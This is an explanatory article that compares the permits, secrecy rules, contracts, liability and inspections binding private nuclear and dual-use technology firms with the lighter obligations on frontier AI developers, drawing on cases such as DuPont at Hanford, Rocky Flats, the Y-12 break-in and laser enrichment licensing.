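# Obligations on private developers of nuclear and other dual-use high-stakes technologies, compared with frontier AI developers

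## What is a high-stakes dual-use technology, and how can a state bind the firms that build it?

A dual-use technology has legitimate civil uses but can also cause mass harm or serve as a weapon. Nuclear energy, research on dangerous microbes and industrial chemistry are the long-standing examples. Private companies do much of the work in all three fields, and over the decades governments have bound them with permits, background checks, secrecy laws, inspections and rules about who pays after an accident. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a more recent example. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have so far worked under much lighter obligations. In 2026, politicians, scholars and some of the companies' executives argued over how much of the older rules should apply to them.

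US law bans private nuclear weapons, but no such ban covers AI systems. Under section 2122 of *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, published on the US government's GovInfo site, no person anywhere in the world may knowingly develop, make, acquire, possess or use an atomic weapon outside the government's own programme. A "person" in this statute can be a company. Offenders face at least 25 years in prison and a fine of up to $2 million, under the penalty section, also on GovInfo. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the most powerful AI systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials". Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, used that remark in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* to argue for state ownership.

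Other insiders prefer a different nuclear comparison. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reported the views of a former OpenAI safety lead. The comparison matters because US law forbids private nuclear weapons but allows licensed private nuclear power plants, so treating AI "like nuclear" could mean either banning private ownership or licensing it.

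### What makes a technology dual-use

The US government defines dual-use items in its Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a dual-use item has civil applications as well as terrorist, military or mass-destruction ones. The official list is broad, and its ten categories, given in University of South Alabama's *Examples of dual-use items*, include lasers, marine equipment and navigation gear as well as nuclear items, microorganisms and toxins. High-stakes dual-use technologies are those whose misuse or failure could kill very many people.

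A centrifuge plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for a bomb. Botulinum toxin treats muscle spasms and is also one of the most poisonous substances known. Thiodiglycol goes into inks and dyes, and armies have used it to make mustard gas. For AI, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) gives the example of software that searches other software for flaws, which defenders can use to fix the flaws and attackers can use to break in. It also points out that a drone able to deliver a parcel by itself needs few new abilities to deliver a bomb.

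Brundage and colleagues described AI as dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is", so it fits awkwardly among dual-use technologies. An official can identify the step at which reactor fuel starts to become bomb material, but a general-purpose AI model's useful and dangerous abilities are often the same, so there may be no such step. The example of flaw-finding software is also no longer hypothetical. In 2026 Amodei, who co-wrote the 2018 work with 25 others, cited Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview as proof that AI models now pose serious risks to cybersecurity.

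A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training is the costly computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system. Firms that only build products on another company's model are not frontier developers. In late 2026 the main American frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), from the Bulgarian news site Actualno, mentions a lawsuit to stop AI development that names the same five groups as defendants. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) also counts Microsoft among the large AI companies. Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba.

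### The instruments of the state

A government that wants to control what such firms do has eight main instruments.

- A monopoly reserves an activity to the state. The President decides when the US armed forces receive atomic weapons or may have them made, under a provision that GovInfo publishes, although private contractors do much of the physical work.
- A licence is official permission without which an activity is illegal. The authority grants it on conditions and can take it back. A power company needs one to own or run a reactor.
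- Vetting means checks on people, owners or customers before they get access to something. An engineer must pass a government background investigation before seeing a warhead design.
- Secrecy rules forbid people to pass on what they know. In the United States, information on the design of nuclear weapons is secret from its creation, so a physicist who works out a new warhead may not publish it, even if no official has ever stamped the page.
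- Under export control, goods, software or know-how may go abroad, or to foreigners, only with permission. A maker of uranium enrichment equipment, one of the examples in RPI's *Identifying Items Controlled by EAR*, cannot simply ship it to a foreign buyer.
- Inspection puts outsiders inside the plant. International inspectors visit chemical factories to check that nobody there is making weapons.
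- Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. If a reactor contaminates the farms around it, the farmers can claim compensation.
- A reporting duty obliges a firm to tell the authorities what has happened. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, as Jonathan Tam, in *United States*, explains.

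Most nuclear firms are subject to several of these at once. AI developers face fewer, largely from individual American states. Several bills in Congress would add independent audits and pre-deployment evaluations, but Tam notes that none has become law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says federal legislation has largely stalled, though that could change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses.

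In the meantime, the executive branch has relied on powers it already had. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Informal talks ended the restriction within weeks. Export controls, which are meant to police foreign sales, can therefore halt an AI product very quickly. But outsiders don't learn what the company agreed to in such talks, and the next company can't tell what the rule is. Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, two legal scholars cited in the paper, make roughly this complaint about "presidential regulation", which they consider less transparent, less accountable and less stable than a statute.

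### Who does the supervising

"The Commission" in American nuclear statutes originally meant the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress broke up in the 1970s because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) succeeded it on the civil side, and licenses and inspects reactors and the users of nuclear material. The weapons work went to what is now the Department of Energy, where the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the warheads and oversees the contractors who run the laboratories and factories.

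The Commerce Department, through BIS, handles export permits for most dual-use goods, but not for those that other agencies control. University of Washington's *Dual-Use* lists the State Department, the Department of Energy and the NRC as having their own export controls. A nuclear supplier may therefore first need to work out which agency to apply to.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that states do not secretly build bombs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, and can send inspectors to any of its 193 member states. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares these bodies with other arms agreements and stresses how little the IAEA can do by itself. The IAEA reports violations to the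 UN Security Council, which decides whether to impose sanctions.

Treaties of this kind bind governments. OPCW inspectors can inspect a private chemical company because its government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and passed a law giving them access. What they may see depends partly on commercial interests. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and according to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected one proposed verification method out of concern for proprietary information. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme while party to that convention until defectors exposed it. Inspections don't guarantee detection either. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors confirmed the violation afterwards.

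### Pressures that are not law

Companies also hold back for fear of losing people they need. This limit, called a reputational constraint, depends on what customers, investors, staff and the public will tolerate.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei is a chief executive describing his own strategy, so his account calls for some caution, but the effect is plausible in an industry that competes hard for a small pool of researchers.

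Investors can push a firm toward caution or speed, because a shareholder may fear a disaster that ruins the company or may want the next product sooner. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, and Actualno reports that the company had repeatedly warned investors beforehand that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. At the end of that month, a few weeks after releasing two new frontier models, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the first stage of training its next model until January.

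A promise is easier to keep when rivals make the same one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators, outside experts with the kind of access an employee has, and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. A company that makes a burdensome promise alone has a reason to want a law that also binds its rivals, and without such a law it can withdraw the promise. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body as a middle option between voluntary promises and law. It would be modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

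### Rules that bind before harm and rules that bite after it

Licences, background checks and export permits bind a firm before anyone gets hurt, because the work may not begin without them. Liability applies after harm, when a court orders the firm to pay, though the prospect of paying is meant to make the firm careful in advance. The ban on private nuclear weapons also binds before harm, even though the prison sentence comes later, because possession is itself the crime. Incident reports fall in the middle, since they follow one failure and may prevent a worse one.

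Liability works poorly for the largest harms. A company worth $10 billion loses everything whether it causes $10 billion of damage or $1 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to spend more on preventing the bigger accident. Insurance and government guarantees change how much the firm stands to lose, but they do not always make it more careful.

Rules that bind firms beforehand have a different weakness, because they require officials to know what to look for. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He says this is why Anthropic at first supported only disclosure laws, since a detailed safety code from 2023 or 2024 might have created paperwork and missed the real dangers. By 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough to justify mandatory outside testing, with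 a government power to block a model's release. This is close to pre-deployment approval, under which a developer may not release a model until an authority or authorised body has agreed.

Even so, an authority needs some way to measure danger before it can approve or refuse. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, notes that nuclear facilities are sorted into hazard categories with required safeguards for each, while AI has no common scale and developers write their own. It proposes that federal agencies and national laboratories create a common scale within six months. That is a short deadline, given that until recently even supporters of regulation thought the risks too vague to write into law.

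### Rules on a material, a facility, a firm or a use

Rules can also differ in whether they apply to a material, a facility, a firm or a use. The Department of Energy's *Atomic Energy Act 1954* lists separate parts for nuclear materials, weapons and licences. A laboratory with a little plutonium and no reactor must follow the rules on materials, while a power company also needs a licence for its plant under section 2131. Other rules concern the firm, such as who owns it and whether a foreign government could influence it. Some rules concern use, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows toxic chemicals in medicine and research but forbids the same chemicals as weapons.

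Nuclear control relies heavily on controlling the material, because it is scarce and hard to make. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the comparison with AI fails here, because nuclear technology depends on finite raw materials from a few places, whereas a trained model is software, and anyone who has it can copy it. Brundage and colleagues noted in 2018 that researchers often reproduced new AI algorithms within days or weeks.

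The objection is strong against any scheme that would count and guard models like fuel rods, but weaker against controls on the inputs used to build them. Frontier training needs large numbers of advanced chips, which are physical objects that customs officers can stop. This helps explain why Amodei, as The Irish Times (2026) reported, likened selling such chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

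A rule on the facility could cover the data centre, but a finished model can leave the building as a file. A rule on use can be hard to apply because harmful and innocent requests may look alike. California's law applies to the firm, while Amodei's proposal applies to the model once its training has used more than a set amount of computing power, much as aviation authorities test a type of aircraft. Both approaches assume that the developer still controls its model. A thief who copies the weights has the whole system, and the developer may not notice the theft because its own copy is still in place.

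## May a private company make nuclear weapons?

In the United States, a private company may make nuclear weapons only for the government, and no agency can license it to make them for itself. Private contractors assemble American warheads, machine the uranium parts and manage the laboratories that design the weapons, all on government-owned sites.

### What the law forbids

A company may legally work on a warhead only as part of a programme that the President has approved. Section 92 of the Atomic Energy Act (42 U.S.C. § 2122) bans making nuclear weapons, except for work under section 91 (42 U.S.C. § 2121). Section 91 authorises the Atomic Energy Commission, now the Department of Energy, to do military research and to produce weapons and weapon parts. Production also needs the President's "express consent and direction", which the department must obtain at least once a year.

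Section 2122 has a list of forbidden acts very similar to that in section 2131, the licensing rule for reactors, but it offers no licence. Under section 2121, the President may transfer non-nuclear parts, military reactors and nuclear material to an allied country, but not a finished weapon, even if the ally is a close one. To receive weapon parts or weapon material, the ally must already have made "substantial progress" on weapons of its own.

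In 2004 Congress widened the ban by adding the words "participate in the development of", so a firm can now commit the crime long before any bomb exists. It also extended the ban to acts abroad that have some American connection, such as an American offender, an American victim or government property. In 2023 Congress added a much milder offence to the section: wilfully blocking a vehicle carrying a nuclear weapon or its parts, which carries a fine of up to $1,000.

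The penalties have changed even more. Until 1969, a court could impose the death penalty on someone who broke the ban in order to injure the United States. From then until 2004, an offender without that motive faced at most ten years in prison. Under the U.S. Code, the minimum is now 25 years, rising to 30 for anyone who uses or threatens to use a weapon, and to life if someone dies. The maximum fine of $2 million is small for a large company, so the deterrent is mostly the prospect of prison for the people who run it.

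Britain has a similar but looser ban. Under the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001*, anyone who develops, produces, possesses or transfers a nuclear weapon faces up to life imprisonment. The offence includes helping someone else acquire a weapon, if the helper has reason to believe the act will have that effect. It also covers nuclear explosives not intended as weapons, so a private company may not use them to blast canals or mines.

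But the Secretary of State, a British minister, may authorise any of these acts "on such terms as he thinks fit", and may later change or withdraw the permission. The permission needs no annual renewal, and the Act does not limit it to a particular department. The minister could therefore legally permit a private firm to own a bomb, which the American statute does not let the President do. In practice, Britain has kept its warheads in government hands and has used this power to make the work of the weapons factory's staff lawful.

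### DuPont's dollar

Governments hire companies for this work because companies have had the skilled staff to do it. According to NNSA's *System of Management and Operating Contracts*, the American arrangement began in the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme, when the Army used contracts to attract and keep scientists and engineers. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 allowed the new Atomic Energy Commission to continue hiring private organisations to run government plants.

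The best-known of the wartime contracts was with DuPont, the chemical company. In late 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, asked it to design, build and operate the plutonium factories, which were eventually built at Hanford in Washington State. DuPont knew nothing about reactors, but it had more experience than almost anyone of turning a laboratory process into a very large plant. The company was reluctant because it doubted that the process would work and wanted to protect its reputation.

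In the 1930s, a Senate committee under Gerald Nye investigated the profits that arms makers earned from the First World War. DuPont had sold enormous quantities of explosives to the Allies, and its executives had to publicly defend the company against the charge that such firms were "merchants of death". They did not want to repeat this over a secret weapon of unprecedented power, so DuPont agreed to work for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The government received the patents on anything DuPont invented in the project, so the company could not use the war to monopolize a future atomic industry. DuPont also made clear that it wanted to leave the project after the war.

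The government paid all of DuPont's expenses and promised to cover its losses if something went wrong, which was valuable to a company about to run the first large reactors. Those reactors, at Hanford, made the plutonium for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. General Electric took over the site in September 1946, and Groves later recalled that government auditors had asked DuPont to return 33 cents of its one-dollar fee because the contract had ended early.

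DuPont returned in 1950, when the government asked it to build and run another plutonium complex, at Savannah River in South Carolina. The company again took the job for a dollar, and it stayed until 1989.

A one-dollar fee removes the suspicion that a firm wants more bombs because it earns more from them, but it also leaves the government very little to take away if the firm does the job badly. DuPont's concern for its reputation and desire to win the war may have been enough, but it's hard to build a permanent system on either, and later contracts relied on financial incentives instead.

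### How a contractor runs a government plant

The usual name for this arrangement is "government-owned, contractor-operated", and the private firm that runs the site is its management and operating contractor. One example is Pantex, the plant near Amarillo, Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. The government owns the plant, as NNSA's *FY 2025 Strategic Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* (2025) shows, and PanTeXas Deterrence manages and operates it. The government also owns the plutonium, the finished warheads and the designs. The contractor has nothing it could sell to another customer, and it has no say in whether or where the armed forces use the weapons.

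The staff work for the contractor and are not civil servants, but in practice they stay with the plant when the contractor changes. GovCon Wire's *BWXT-Fluor-SOC-Texas A&M Team Awarded NNSA Contract for Pantex Plant Management, Operations* (2024) describes the handover at Pantex, where PanTeXas Deterrence had to offer jobs to all the existing employees it needed for the contract and take over their benefit plans. A new contractor mostly brings a new layer of managers. This preserves skills that exist almost nowhere else, but changing the contractor may do little to fix problems with the workforce's habits or the state of the buildings.

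Daalder's case for state ownership of AI relies on the ban on private nuclear weapons, but the state that enforces this ban still leaves the daily weapons work to companies. People who want to treat AI like nuclear weapons tend to leave this out. Under the same arrangement, a frontier AI developer would keep many of its engineers and managers but lose its model weights, its data centres and every customer except the state.

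The contractors are mostly joint ventures, each set up to bid for one site. The table combines the membership listed in the Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (July 2026) with a news report about Sandia. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear part of the warheads. According to NNSA's *Sandia National Laboratories*, Sandia develops and tests specialised non-nuclear components and produces some of them.

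| Site | Main weapons work | Contractor | Who is behind it | Contract runs to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Nuclear design, plutonium | Triad National Security | Battelle, University of California, Texas A&M University | October 2028 |
| Livermore | Nuclear design | Lawrence Livermore National Security | Bechtel, University of California, Babcock & Wilcox, Amentum | September 2031, according to NNSA; September 2026 on the July list |
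| Sandia | Non-nuclear components | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia | Honeywell | April 2027, with an extension to as late as April 2037 |
| Pantex | Assembly and disassembly | PanTeXas Deterrence | BWXT, Fluor, SOC, Texas A&M University System | October 2029, with options to 2044 |
| Y-12 | Uranium parts and storage | Consolidated Nuclear Security | Bechtel, Leidos, ATK Launch Systems, SOC | September 2027 |
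| Kansas City | Non-nuclear components | Honeywell Federal Manufacturing & Technologies | Honeywell | September 2030 |

Honeywell runs two of the six sites alone. Bechtel, SOC, the University of California and Texas A&M each have a part in two.

### What the contractor earns and what it can lose

When PanTeXas Deterrence took charge in November 2024, Pantex (2024) put the value of its contract at $1.5 billion a year for up to 20 years. That figure covers the running of the whole plant, including wages, materials and construction, which the government reimburses. The contractor earns a much smaller fee on top. For example, when Lockheed ran the Sandia laboratory, GovCon Wire reported that the contract was worth around $25 million a year to the company. Sandia was then spending a little over $2 billion a year, so the fee was about one percent of its spending.

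The July list shows a mixture of fixed and award fees at Los Alamos, Sandia, Pantex and Y-12, and award fees alone at Livermore and Kansas City. An award fee depends on the contractor's performance, and NNSA decides how much of it to pay. NNSA first publishes a plan with the criteria for the year. After the year ends, it collects evidence from its headquarters and field offices, grades the contractor on each goal, and writes a report with an overall grade. Under federal purchasing rules, a rating of Excellent earns the contractor 91 to 100 percent of the available award fee, Very Good 76 to 90 percent, Good 51 to 75 percent, Satisfactory no more than 50 percent, and Unsatisfactory nothing.

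In the 2025 fiscal year, the Kansas City contractor delivered 99.8 percent of the components it owed. NNSA's *KCNSC FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026) rated it Excellent and gave it 92 percent of its award fee. NNSA's *LANL FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026) rated the Los Alamos contractor one grade lower, with only a Good on one of its six goals, and gave it 89 percent. A difference of three percentage points, in a fee that is a small share of the budget, is a weak incentive to move up a grade. The scheme seems better suited to penalizing poor performance than to rewarding small improvements.

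NNSA, the contractor's only customer, can also change the criteria after the year has begun. The plan for Pantex covered a period starting in November 2024. In February 2025, after a change of administration, NNSA removed language on diversity, equity and inclusion from one objective, and in March it revised the passages on climate and energy. A licensed company's duties would usually change only through new regulations.

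NNSA can cut a contractor's fee sharply after an accident. In February 2014, a drum of waste that Los Alamos had packed with the wrong absorbent burst in an underground repository in New Mexico, and the repository stayed shut for almost three years. NNSA cut that year's fee for the Los Alamos contractor by about $57 million, roughly nine-tenths of what it could have earned. The University of California and Bechtel led this contractor. NNSA later ended its contract, which had options running to 2026, after what Exchange Monitor calls a series of safety and management mishaps.

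The university nonetheless returned in 2018 as a member of Triad, the non-profit team that replaced the for-profit contractor. In Defense Daily's *Returning Nuke Weapons Lab to Non-Profit Structure Key in Big Contract Win*, a university executive speaking for the winning side said it was crucial to have removed the profit-seeking mindset from the laboratory. His argument was about good management, but it recalls DuPont's worry 75 years earlier about profiting from bombs.

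Dismissing a contractor is also slow. Don't Bank on the Bomb, a campaign against investment in nuclear weapons, reports in *BWX Technologies-led joint venture, including Fluor, to manage and operate Pantex Plant* that NNSA decided in 2020 to end its contract with Consolidated Nuclear Security, which then ran both Pantex and Y-12. NNSA cited a failure to meet safety and security standards that amounted to "unacceptable risk". It chose a joint venture of Fluor and Amentum as the replacement. It then cancelled that award, worth up to $28 billion, and announced that it would extend the incumbent's contract, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA kills controversial award to manage main weapons production sites*. Consolidated Nuclear Security kept Pantex until the end of October 2024 and still runs Y-12.

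NNSA has few firms to choose from. It says that holding several competitions at once makes it hard for bidders to find qualified senior managers, and that each competition takes a great deal of NNSA staff time. Six of its eight contracts were due to expire in 2026 and 2027, so it planned to stagger the competitions and sign longer contracts. It decided not to hold a competition for Sandia, and posted a justification for keeping Honeywell's subsidiary for up to ten more years. The extension could be worth about $63.55 billion, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends Sandia Management Contract By Up to 10 Years*. Long contracts help a contractor keep good people and finish projects that take a decade. But they also make the threat of replacement less credible, and that threat is much of the government's leverage over a contractor whose costs it pays.

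### Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant, outside Denver, made the plutonium cores of American warheads. The federal government owned the plant, and Rockwell International ran it from 1975. In June 1989 agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided it to look for evidence of environmental crimes, including illegal storage of hazardous waste and pollution of streams that fed local drinking-water reservoirs.

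Rockwell lost the contract within months. In March 1992 it pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and paid a fine of $18.5 million, then a record for hazardous-waste offences. Congressional auditors found that Rockwell had received more than this in bonuses for running the plant. Prosecutors charged no individuals, although some grand jurors later said publicly that they had wanted to indict people at Rockwell and the Department of Energy.

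The department and Rockwell were both implicated because the department was the plant's owner, its customer and for many years its main supervisor. It wanted plutonium cores and paid the contractor bonuses for producing them. For a long time it also resisted the idea that ordinary waste law applied to its weapons plants. The raid came from other agencies, which had no production targets to meet. Rockwell argued that it had done what its customer asked. That doesn't excuse the pollution, but the case gives little support to the idea that public ownership alone makes a plant safer.

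The government, which owned the site, also had to clean it up. The work took until 2005 and cost about $7 billion, several hundred times Rockwell's fine.

### The break-in at Y-12

Y-12, in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores most of the country's highly enriched uranium for weapons. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists cut through its fences and walked up to the storage building. One of them was Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun. They hung banners, painted slogans and splashed human blood on the walls, and waited to be arrested.

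The Department of Energy's inspector general found that guards had heard the intruders but mistaken the noise for maintenance work. A camera that should have shown them had been broken for months, and false alarms were so common that staff had stopped taking them seriously. Two private firms shared the responsibility. B&W Y-12, owned by Babcock & Wilcox and Bechtel, ran the plant, and the security company WSI supplied the guards.

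Federal officials on the site knew about the backlog of broken equipment, but some told the inspector general that they had not felt free to step in because NNSA's policy was to rely on the contractor's own system for finding and fixing problems. The policy had a sensible purpose, since inspectors who direct every repair soon end up managing the site. At Y-12, however, it led officials who could have demanded working cameras to leave the repairs to the contractor that had failed to make them. NNSA still uses these contractor assurance systems when it grades performance, according to the 2025 reports on Los Alamos and Kansas City, although it combines them with its own reviews.

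After three people with bolt cutters broke in and reached the plant's uranium store, WSI lost its contract and B&W Y-12 lost roughly $12 million in fees. In January 2013, the next contract for the plant went to Consolidated Nuclear Security, led by Bechtel, which was also a part-owner of B&W Y-12. The competition for that contract had begun before the break-in. B&W Y-12 continued to run the site until the new contractor started in July 2014, almost two years after the break-in.

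A share of $12 million is a small loss for a company of Bechtel's size. The embarrassment, including hearings in Congress, probably did more harm, and it hurt the guard company more than the firms that managed the plant.

### Britain takes its weapons factory back

Britain used a version of the same system for almost three decades. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, at Aldermaston and Burghfield in Berkshire, designs, builds and maintains the country's warheads. Private consortia managed it from 1993. The last, made up of Lockheed Martin, Serco and Jacobs, had a contract due to run until 2025. The Ministry of Defence owned the sites, and the consortium held the shares in the company that employed the staff.

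In November 2020 the Defence Secretary, Ben Wallace, announced that the ministry would end the contract early, and on 1 July 2021 it took over all the shares. The staff kept working for the same company. The government said the change would simplify its relationship with the establishment, make management of the deterrent more agile and give better value for money. It did not accuse the consortium of a safety failure. Ministers said the old arrangement was outdated now that Britain was preparing to build a new warhead and wanted to invest heavily in the sites.

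In January 2020 the National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, reported that a new warhead assembly plant at Burghfield was about six years late and that its expected cost had risen from some £730 million to £1.8 billion. The ministry paid for the overrun because the contracts had left most of the financial risk with the public. A government in that position pays private managers a fee and still bears the consequences of their mistakes, so it may reasonably question whether the fee is worth paying.

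The American government bears much the same risk, but instead of nationalising the work it has given contractors longer contracts and held fewer competitions. Nationalisation did not quickly solve the problem at Burghfield, where the assembly plant was still unfinished well after the ministry took over. Some of the trouble came from building to exacting nuclear safety standards on a crowded site and from starting work before the design was settled, which a change of owner does not fix.

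## What permission does a civil nuclear company need, and what conditions come with it?

An American company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before it can enrich uranium, make reactor fuel or run a power reactor. Unlike the contractors at the weapons plants, it may own its factory and its uranium, choose its customers and keep the profit. It must show beforehand that it can work safely, admit inspectors for as long as the plant runs, and keep records of its nuclear material down to the gram. The requirements increase with the amount of bomb-usable material it holds.

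### How uranium became private property

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government owned all fissile material (the plutonium and uranium that can sustain a chain reaction) and the plants that produced it. Companies could take part only as contractors. The Eisenhower administration wanted a civil nuclear industry, partly to compete with Soviet and British reactors abroad, and in 1954 Congress passed a new Act that let companies own reactors under licence. The government still owned the fuel and leased it to them. Congress did not allow private ownership of special nuclear material, the legal term for plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium, until 1964. Enrichment remained a government business until the 1990s, when Congress turned it into a corporation, now called Centrus, and the government sold it.

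Government ownership of the material had not prevented losses. In the mid-1960s the Atomic Energy Commission found that the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation, a private processor in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not explain the loss of more than 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for several bombs. Some American officials later suspected it had gone to Israel. Nobody has proved this, and some of the uranium may have stuck to the pipes or left with the waste.

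The nuclear fuel company NUMEC paid the US government about a million dollars for uranium missing from its plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. The Atomic Energy Commission had assumed that companies would protect their uranium because they had to pay for any losses. But the charge was based on the cost of producing the uranium, and a country that wanted a bomb would have paid far more. After the Apollo case, the commission wrote much stricter rules on how companies must account for and guard nuclear material.

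### Global Laser Enrichment's two licences

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to 3 to 5 percent for most power reactors and to around 90 percent for weapons. Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), which enriches uranium with lasers, has gone through American licensing twice. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Global Laser Enrichment (GLE)*, the company received its first licence in September 2012, for a plant in North Carolina. It never built the plant, and it gave up the licence in January 2021 as part of a sale to Silex Systems of Australia and Cameco of Canada.

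The second plant is planned for a site near Paducah, Kentucky, where a closed government factory left 200,000 tonnes of depleted uranium that still contains some uranium-235. GLE's application had to cover environment, safety and security, and the NRC let the company submit the parts separately. The staff accepted it for review on 4 August 2025. The NRC's *Acceptance of Global Laser Enrichment, LLC Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility License Application* (2025) sets an 18-month schedule and estimates 10,300 hours of work at $317 an hour, plus $800,000 for outside contractors. GLE pays this fee of about $4.07 million, which is less than a quarter of one percent of the plant's $1.76 billion cost. The staff expected the review to need about 40 percent fewer resources than those for earlier enrichment plants.

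The NRC also looks at whether the company can pay for its project. In the 1990s, before another enrichment company could start work, the NRC required its owners to put in at least 30 percent of the cost and secure firm commitments for the rest. The company also had to have long-term sales contracts at prices that covered its expenses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Global Laser Enrichment, LLC; (Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility)* (2026), the notice that opened the case to the public, gives these conditions as one way to meet the financial test.

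Anyone whose interests the plant might affect then had 60 days to ask for a hearing before a panel of administrative judges. People who wanted to see protected security documents before asking had ten days to request them, and usually had to submit fingerprints, pass a background check and pay $369.

The Kentucky Resources Council, an environmental group, filed a petition in May 2026 that questioned the Energy Department's authority to hand over the depleted uranium and criticized GLE for relying on generic environmental data. WKMS's *Ky. environmental group appealing petition to halt Global Laser Enrichment licensing process* (2026) reported that the judges rejected the petition in July. The group had based its claim to a hearing on a member who lived 17 miles from the site, more than three times the greatest distance at which the NRC had previously presumed that an enrichment plant could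 affect a resident. The judges also turned away a Paducah resident, who had not given his address and telephone number, and ruled that none of the objections qualified for a hearing anyway.

US law requires a hearing on every enrichment licence, even if nobody objects. For Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), judges at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would have had three months to decide whether the staff's review was adequate. In August, the commissioners cancelled this check in their decision *Global Laser Enrichment, LLC (Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility)* (2026). They reopened the objectors' case, which the judges had already closed, and declared that it counted as the required hearing. GLE therefore met the requirement even though no objector in that case had got far enough to present evidence.

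GLE received its licence on 30 November 2026, two months early. The NRC called the review "twice as fast" as past reviews of commercial enrichment plants, according to Freedom Bunker's *NRC Clears GLE's Paducah Laser Enrichment Plant Two Months Early* (2026). The licence allows enrichment up to 8 percent. GLE has started clearing the site, but Fakti.bg's *US approves first laser uranium enrichment plant* notes that the company has not yet made a final investment decision.

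### After the licence

A company with a licence must still pass an inspection before it can bring in uranium. TRISO-X, a subsidiary of the reactor company X-energy, received a 40-year licence in February 2026 for a fuel plant in Tennessee. According to POWER's *TRISO-X Secures First-Ever NRC Category II License for Commercial Advanced Nuclear Fuel* (2026), NRC inspectors must first complete an operational readiness review to check that the plant, its procedures and its staff match what the company promised. Inspections continue for as long as the plant runs. At power reactors and the most sensitive fuel plants, the NRC keeps inspectors permanently on site. The industry's own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, also inspects reactors, and reactor owners must carry accident insurance.

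A company that wants to do something its license doesn't cover must get the license amended. Urenco, which runs an enrichment plant in New Mexico, asked in November 2023 to raise its enrichment limit from 5.5 percent to just under 10 percent. The NRC approved the change in December 2024 and, after another readiness review, let the company begin on 30 September 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Urenco USA gets OK to enrich uranium up to 10 percent* (2025). The process took 22 months, although the plant was already running and used the same kind of machines. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to seek approval before a model's first release and again before each large increase in its abilities.

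The NRC can fine a company that breaks the rules. The Atomic Energy Act sets a maximum of $100,000 per violation per day, which adjustments for inflation have more than tripled. The NRC can also suspend or revoke the licence, for example if the company lied in its application. After revoking a licence, it may immediately take back the nuclear material. In cases of extreme importance to defence or public safety, it may enter the plant and run it, but must compensate the owner.

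The NRC almost never goes that far with a large plant, because shutting it down is usually enough. A company can budget for a fine, but a closed plant earns nothing while the company still owes wages and debt payments. In 1991 the NRC ordered Sequoyah Fuels, a uranium processor in Oklahoma, to keep its plant shut after inspectors learned that managers had known about contamination under it and had not promptly reported it. The plant reopened in 1992, released a cloud of toxic gas that November, and soon closed for good.

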